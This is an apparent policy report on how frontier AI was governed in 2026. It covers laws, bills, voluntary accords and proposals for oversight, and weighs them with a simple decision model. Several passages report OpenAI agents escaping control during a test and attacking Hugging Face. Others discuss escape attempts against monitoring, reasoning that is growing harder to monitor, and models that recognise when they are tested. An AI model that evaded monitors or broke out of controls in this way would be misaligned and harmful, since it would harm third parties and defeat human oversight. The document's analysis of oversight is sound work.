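Staff who talk to evaluators may also risk their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and the case became public on 1 October. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accuses them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside evaluator, without following the proper procedures. The three say that they acted within their duties. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak think they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators, and that Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI denies that it dismisses people for raising concerns.

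Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers passed on. Either way, the case gives OpenAI's employees a reason to be careful about what they tell embedded evaluators, for whom frank conversations are one of the main benefits of working inside a company.

Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays a Wired report that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, frustrated that the company was reluctant to publish unwelcome findings. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He told the New York City Council on 5 October that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. People who resign in protest aren't typical of their colleagues, so their testimony is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it is better evidence that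 some informed employees did not trust the companies' internal procedures.

Meta agreed to appear at the same hearing. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, and Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite receiving one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that breaks it risks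 bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its embedded assessments. But the company chose the evaluators and agreed on different terms with each, and the accord gives nobody the power to declare those terms inadequate.

The White House's earlier voluntary commitments, from 2023 and 2024, are a discouraging precedent. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online survey of company conduct, gives the 16 companies that signed them an average compliance score of 53%. The first seven, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 44.6%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have security measures they haven't disclosed, but a promise is of little use to a regulator if nobody can check whether it has been kept.

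### From today's models to stronger ones

With the models of 2026, companies have regulated themselves mainly by learning from accidents. Agents break into something, someone notices, and the company pauses and improves its safeguards. This is tolerable while victims can notice and repair the damage, although Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the test.

The method becomes riskier as models grow more capable. Suppose a company's models make 80 serious escape attempts a year, and its monitoring has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. The company might accept those odds if the worst result were a break-in whose damage the victim could repair. If a single escape could do irreversible harm, the company would want the yearly chance below 1%, so its monitoring could miss no more than about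 one attempt in 8,000.

Monitoring may also become harder. OpenAI monitors a model partly by having other models read its written reasoning. According to Mediafax, Pachocki admitted in September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The dismissed researchers warned OpenAI's board that such reasoning could become opaque to human supervisors. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results also don't carry over well from one setting to another. A good safety record with one model is therefore limited evidence about a much stronger successor, especially one that can recognise when it is being tested.

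Stronger models can also make better monitors, so detection might keep up. Outsiders could check this if evaluators regularly tried to get past a company's monitoring and published how often they succeeded. METR ran an exercise of this kind on Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, with the company's cooperation.

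## Laws and proposals: what public oversight exists

METR could test Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic agreed. A government can compel a company to cooperate, but as of early December 2026, few governments had given themselves that power over AI developers. The US state laws already in force mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. The European Union can also take a dangerous model off its market. Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, though members of both parties have introduced bills.

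### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 50 times as much. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below this threshold because of its capabilities or number of users.

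Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, 3% of sales in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

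The Act covers models that a company places on the EU market. Anthropic was using three unreleased models in the autumn of 2026, and a developer in that position could argue that most of its duties under the Act had not yet begun. However, companies that sign a voluntary code of practice are expected to assess risks during development, including loss of control.

### State laws in the United States

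California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so part of the law applies before a model is released. A catastrophe here means a single event that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

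The state doesn't judge the quality of a company's framework, so a company can comply by setting weak standards and meeting them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before.

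Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if harm is imminent, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The public doesn't see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers similar developers, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois had passed its own frontier-model safety bill, SB 315, by June, when Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared state laws with a federal draft.

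The Hugging Face attack shows that the length of the reporting period may matter little. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on 21 July, a day after discovering it. That would have met both New York's and California's deadlines. The worse delay came before the discovery, and a duty to monitor could shorten that delay in a way that a reporting deadline can't.

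SB 53 may not have required a report. It counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether it does.

California Governor Newsom recently signed two laws on the people who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), neither law forces a frontier developer to hire a verifier. They prepare a supply of qualified checkers, which California would need before making checks compulsory.

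*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how the state puts these laws into practice will affect policy elsewhere. Tino Cuéllar, one of Ziosi's twelve co-authors, is an Anthropic executive. Regulators often need advice from people who know the industry, but his position is relevant when weighing the paper's argument.

### California's plan for stronger powers

In September 2026, after the summer's escapes, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose tougher rules. Some of the ideas, including a "kill switch" for emergencies, came from the bill Newsom had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). The agencies published their 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

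The report recommends that the state, instead of each company, set minimum safety standards. Licensed verifiers would test models during training and development as well as after release, and the state could revoke the licence of any verifier that lacked independence or skill. According to CalMatters, the report also recommends that California consider having officials assign the verifiers. That would stop a company from replacing a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. But developers would still control access to the evidence unless the law also gave verifiers a right to it.

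Critical incidents would have to be reported to the state within 48 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the duty would extend to loss of control like that in the Hugging Face attack. This wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline because it would remove doubt about whether such an attack counts as a critical incident.

Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order it to do so. OpenAI's 35-second cut-off suggests that a shutdown is feasible for a model running on the company's own computers. A shutdown would not help much with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running it.

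The most novel proposal would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. If a statute used that wording as its trigger, the limit would begin very late, because METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI can speed up research a great deal while people still direct it.

A more modest recommendation is to require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials would then have a warning before AI development stopped involving people, and outsiders would have one of the figures that Chan and colleagues say they need to judge whether the loop of AI developing AI can sustain itself.

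None of this has legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reports and shutdown powers. Newsom will leave office in January. He is widely expected to run for president, which gives him a reason to overstate the plan's certainty. Anthropic welcomed the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation, but the company's published comment did not endorse the shutdown power.

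### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report critical incidents.
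- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and undergo a yearly audit.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion. A federally licensed verifier must assess it continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.

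The access rule would only partly address the main weakness of METR's work at Anthropic. A verifier would have a legal right to the evidence, and the government could see it if necessary, but the public might still get only a redacted version.

The upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent billions on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would avoid the audits, even if it used the model to build a successor. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, based on a framework that would include such a laboratory. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover developers of very large models that have either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending.

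The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Fines for disobeying could reach $10 million a day, about 5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. The criminal penalties for wilful violations may therefore deter companies more than the fines.

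Anthropic's draft restricts the government more, requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. Court approval guards against an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons, but it could delay action in an emergency. Both bills also limit intervention to cases involving more than $1 billion of damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far had caused that much harm, though either power could apply to a foreseeable risk before the harm occurred.

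The July text would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan has since changed her position, and on 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, the revised bill adds a category of catastrophic risk from RSI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that it would also require disclosures and audits of RSI, and that Obernolte had not signed on. As of 26 November, Broadband Breakfast had found no published text of the revised bill.

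### Other bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act proposed by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, exists only as an outline. It calls for federal safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and an emergency power to stop models, while leaving states free to go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) doesn't specify how large a developer or model would have to be for the rules to apply. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, which *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes as a testing process led by the federal standards institute.

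The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but its definitions could exclude a similar incident. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, while OpenAI's breach began in a test, with a model the company had not released. The bill also requires a system to have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. If the final text applies this to each model separately, a new model would be exempt in the months when people know least about it.

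MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill that would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it. Access would last 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from bureaucratic delays, but it makes the safeguard depend on the NSA having enough staff.

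The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would stop the training and modification of models above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, and then ban superintelligence permanently. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

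*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, warns that disputes over definitions and scope have often delayed AI legislation. The table shows how many of these disputes remain.

| Measure | What triggers it | Who checks | Strongest power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission's decision | The company and the EU's AI Office | Withdrawal from the EU market | In force |
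| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | The company; the attorney general enforces | Fines | In force |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that verify or audit AI | The state vets the checkers | Standards for checkers | Enacted; agencies are preparing to apply them |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | The company and a state office | Fines | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 |
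| California's November report | Levels not set; includes research automation | Licensed verifiers | Shutdown orders and limits on RSI | Recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 operations; more duties with higher revenue and spending | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Suspension, including of internal use | In committee; revision under way |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Frontier models; levels not stated | Outside evaluators | Emergency halt | Outline |
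| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million training cost and $500 million revenue | Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | Models the Commerce Department would define | The NSA | Conditions on release | In committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations; the ban depends on capability | A new federal department | Pause and permanent ban | In committee |

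Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need about four Republicans to pass one. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.

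### What the White House has done

The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House asked Anthropic in spring 2026 not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos. Officials seem to have worried about the model's hacking abilities, and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve new customers and the government at once. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that no law authorized the White House to block the model, and that the White House had no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could have refused, but this would have worsened its relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

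The concern about Mythos was reasonable, but an informal request is a poor way to act on it. Other developers can't tell which abilities will prompt a similar request, the company has no hearing where it can contest the request, and the public may never learn of it. The emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act would give the government more power than it had over Mythos, but it would also require officials to explain how they used that power.

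On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that allows developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The administration has kept to voluntary arrangements since then, including the White House accord in September.

The federal government has binding rules for chips sold abroad. The Commerce Department decides which Chinese companies may buy advanced American processors. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped. In November it also acted against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. These controls affect who can train a large model, but they impose no safety duties on American companies that train one at home.

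### Investigations and a lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can demand internal documents, so its inquiry may uncover facts that companies would not volunteer. The agency has no power to license a model before release.

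California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week of 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court has not yet considered the evidence. A lawsuit can force a company to produce records, and a judgment against OpenAI would give every developer a financial reason to monitor its tests.

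But courts work slowly and usually act after the damage is done. The case may take years, while OpenAI's most capable model changed twice between early September and mid-November. Lawsuits can supplement inspections of models in development but can't replace them.

### Britain, China and the US-China talks

The United Kingdom has a respected government testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier models. A government update on 7 September did not list a bill to create one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

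China has binding rules, mainly for AI services offered to the public. Providers of public chatbots must register them with the authorities and assess their security, and rules for humanlike AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. These rules don't easily cover unreleased research models, and neither do Europe's.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other and each government suspected the other of ordering it. The announcements did not include inspections or limits on training, so they give neither country a way to check whether the other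 is slowing down.

### Which rules depend on AGI

Incident reports, security for model weights, shutdown mechanisms and pre-release tests for hacking would be useful even if models never improved beyond those of December 2026. They address dangers that already exist, as the Hugging Face attack and GPT-6 Cyber show. Bonta's lawsuit also concerns past events. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can support all of these measures, although they may dispute the cost.

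The case for disclosing automated research doesn't depend on AGI either. If METR is even roughly right about Anthropic, companies may produce more dangerous models sooner than officials expect, whether or not those models become general. The case for limiting recursive self-improvement needs a stronger assumption, that such self-improvement is plausible enough to justify slowing useful research.

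On 30 November Amodei outlined one such limit, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports his outline alongside calls from Casar and others for a complete ban. If each full training run takes three months and has to follow the wait, a company could complete a little over two runs a year instead of four. The delay would be smaller if much of the work could go on during the wait. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so his company had already accepted part of the delay he was asking of competitors.

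The case for the Sanders-Casar bill depends most on AGI being within reach, mainly because of the bill's pause. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on it prohibits nothing, but a pause at 10^25 operations would still immediately stop development of ordinary commercial models. The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than the word implies. The Standard reports that the definition includes AI able to take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity, even if it doesn't surpass people in most fields. Crowell & Moring list the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission among the bill's criteria. Some 2026 models have arguably done both, so the ban would cover existing products if a court treated either criterion as sufficient.

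Belief in AGI could also weaken the July FRONTIER Act, under which verifiers assess whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh it. A company that expects its next model to lead to AGI could claim enormous benefits, such as cures for most diseases, and argue that they justify a risk regulators wouldn't accept from an ordinary product. The summary includes no guidance on how verifiers should value benefits that depend on an unproven claim.

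## Choosing a policy while the claim is unsettled

Lawmakers have to decide on these rules before anyone knows whether commercial AI can be scaled to AGI. Waiting is also a decision, because companies keep training models in the meantime.

### A simple decision model

Suppose the claim is either right or wrong, where "right" means at least one of the three versions holds and AGI arrives soon enough for today's rules to matter. A government chooses either light or strong oversight. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the choice. Strong oversight causes a loss of 1 unit whether the claim is right or wrong. If the claim is right, society loses 100 units under light oversight, and strong oversight reduces that loss by 10%.

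| | Claim right | Claim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Light oversight | Lose 100 | Lose nothing |
| Strong oversight | Lose 91 (90 plus the cost of 1) | Lose 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the claim is right, strong oversight pays when

*p* × 10% × 100 > 1, so *p* > 10%

An official can therefore think the claim is probably wrong and still favour strong oversight. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, which is exactly the break-even point. The forum author's estimate of less than 1 in 1,000 for AGI by 2032 is far below it.

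The result depends just as much on how well oversight works. If oversight removes only 2% of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 50%. If it removes less than 1%, it isn't worth its cost even if the claim is certain to be right. Nobody has measured this percentage for AI, so two people who agree about AGI can still disagree about oversight because one has more faith in regulators.

The example also leaves out the dangers of existing models. Suppose existing models cause a loss of 5 units whether or not the claim is right, and oversight removes 10% of that loss too. The break-even probability then falls to 5%. If the present loss is above 10 units, strong oversight is worthwhile even if AGI is impossible.

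Other factors left out of the calculation weaken the case for strong oversight. If the claim is right, AI may also bring large benefits, such as new medicines. If these are worth 200 units and strong oversight forfeits 3% of them through delay, it saves 10 units but loses 6, which raises the break-even probability to 25%. If it forfeits 5%, the loss equals the 10 units saved, so strong oversight is not worthwhile however likely the claim is to be right.

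Rules can also target the wrong risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has seen this several times with its own safety policy. He writes that under a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A legislature may take years to correct a mistake that a company could fix in its own policy within weeks.

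Some losses from AI are even harder to reverse, since nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once people have downloaded them. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage.

The break-even probability also depends on timing and foreign rivals. If half of the loss would occur before the rules took effect, oversight could remove only 5% of the total, and the break-even probability would be 20%. The same is true if half of the loss would come from foreign developers whom the rules don't reach. If both are true, and the two are independent, the break-even probability would be 40%. Strict rules could increase the danger if they let a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

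### The case for leaving development largely to companies

Regulators usually know less than the firms they regulate, and the economist Friedrich Hayek saw this as a general reason to distrust their decisions. In AI the gap is unusually wide. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the people who can test frontier models well increasingly work for private companies. (Nguyen and Tabassi are former AI officials at the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute.) The three add that there is no settled science of assessing such models, so a regulator could enforce a standard that measures the wrong thing.

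Companies can also react faster than Congress. OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while a bill can take several years to pass.

Lost benefits are hard to estimate, and the published figures come from interested parties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a trade association calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects, on its own assumptions, from faster AI adoption. The estimate concerns the burden of many different state laws, so it is little evidence against a single safety law for a few large developers.

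Another risk is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. A yearly audit costing $20 million would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but a fifth of revenue for a start-up with annual sales of $100 million.

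This worry is weaker if rules apply only to the largest models. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) replies that taking part in regulation costs a tiny amount compared with what developers spend on computing power for such models. The worry is stronger if lawmakers extend the rules to open-weight developers and to firms that build products on other companies' models.

### Hassabis's proposed standards body

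A compromise is to let the industry regulate itself under government supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI industry would provide most of its funding. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open.

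Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

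Altman and Musk both called the plan thoughtful, but FINRA is a doubtful model. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", FINRA labelled none, though a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

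Nguyen and colleagues compare a body that depends on industry funding to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. They want funding from outside the industry to pay for writing the safety standards, and AI companies to pay for shared testing equipment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons but wants independent audits and a precise plan for making the scheme compulsory. Without a date for that change, companies could spend years deciding whether the tests had become "effective and robust".

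Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI before Hassabis did, thinks good design can limit regulatory capture. In his design, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All member companies would elect the industry governors together, so no firm would have its own seat. If the body missed a deadline for writing a rule, the supervising agency could write it. A levy on providers of computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. He also wants tests for models that a company uses only internally, which Hassabis's 30-day review before release would miss. These safeguards answer much of the criticism, but Congress would have to pass them into law, and the companies would lobby over the details.

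### The case for public oversight

Companies don't bear most of the harm their models might cause. In the decision model, suppose a company would suffer 5 of the 100 units of loss and outsiders the other 95. A precaution that costs 1 unit and removes 10% of the loss saves society 10 units but the company only half a unit. A company that cared only about its own losses would reject the precaution even if it were certain the claim was right. Lawsuits can make the company pay for more of the harm, but no company can pay out more than it owns.

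Competition makes restraint harder even for executives who care about outsiders. Hassabis writes that developers are in an extremely intense commercial and geopolitical race, and that progress is outpacing their understanding of the technology. A company that delays alone may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival, whereas each company keeps its place if a rule delays everyone equally. Executives therefore have an honest reason to ask for rules they would not adopt alone, besides any advantage the rules might give them over smaller rivals.

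American rules can't remove the pressure from abroad. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* calls it unclear why China would heed an American standards body. Kumar (2026), in *Ahimsa against extinction*, doubts that either the United States or China will slow down alone. Access to the American market gives the US government some influence over foreign companies, but as Kahn points out, a government that builds a model for its own military doesn't need American customers.

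The companies' better information is also a reason for oversight. They know about unreleased models, and the public learns what they choose to disclose. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies decide whether to give outside evaluators access, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. This matters because a company's own account can be wrong. METR found that Anthropic's August report understated its acceleration. If regulators lack information that companies have, requiring companies to disclose it is a more direct remedy than leaving decisions to them.

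Governments may still intervene when oversight is light. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios reports that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. A company that objects to formal rules should compare them with this kind of intervention as well as with complete freedom.

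### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

Amodei wants frontier AI regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party, which could be a government agency or a licensed private organisation, would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release, with protections against political favouritism.

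This is a much stronger power than OpenAI has proposed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan can't stop a release.

The comparison with aircraft works well for the danger to outsiders, since people on the ground can't inspect the planes that fly over them and rely on someone else to do it. It works less well for when the danger arises. An aircraft in a hangar can hardly hurt anyone, while OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Amodei's plan includes security standards and incident reports, but the blocking power he describes applies to deployment. That power would cover the riskiest period only if "deployment" included a company's own use of a model.

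Aviation regulators base their standards on decades of crash investigations. AI evaluators have no similar record, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. They would treat early results as provisional.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024, when it was unclear what form the risks would take, Anthropic concluded that transparency was the right approach. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, and thinks stricter ones may follow if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Anthropic would have to obey these rules, but it is also better prepared for them than most companies.

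### "AI as normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this reasoning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be important as earlier general technologies were, with its effects limited by how fast people and institutions adopt it. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan says he expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

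They recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, for example by repairing software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself, through research and better monitoring of risks. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up to the essay, calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

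According to the first essay, drastic measures would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Stephen Downes, a blogger, quotes three further objections from the follow-up: extraordinary interventions restrict people because of anticipated harms, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government processes.

Resilience has a clear advantage in the decision model because it reduces losses whether the claim is right or wrong. It is also one of the few defences that still work against an open-weight model. Its main difficulty, which the follow-up acknowledges, is that it requires many more people to act. A government can inspect five AI developers more easily than it can persuade every hospital and water company to update its software.

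AI has been slow to affect finished software and company profits, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. METR's findings at Anthropic are harder to reconcile with it, because an AI company can use a new model for research almost at once, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI could change human life more than any earlier technology.

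Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome but don't give probabilities. A median is not enough to choose a policy, because someone whose median forecast is a slow transition over decades may still give a much faster one a 15% chance, and at 15% strong oversight is the better choice in the original example.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the whole discussion. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that worries about rogue superintelligence take over AI policy about once a year, and that such language misdirects public concern. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* links this to regulatory capture, because companies can shape regulation by influencing which risks get attention. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting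 superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

These critics argue from examples instead of measuring how legislators spend their time, and the available evidence is mixed. American states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by the trade association's count, and only a few can have concerned frontier safety, which suggests that talk of AGI has not crowded out other legislation. However, Shrivastava reports that the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Its powers over the most capable models took effect that day. The postponement may have other causes, such as pressure from industry, but the critics would expect this pattern.

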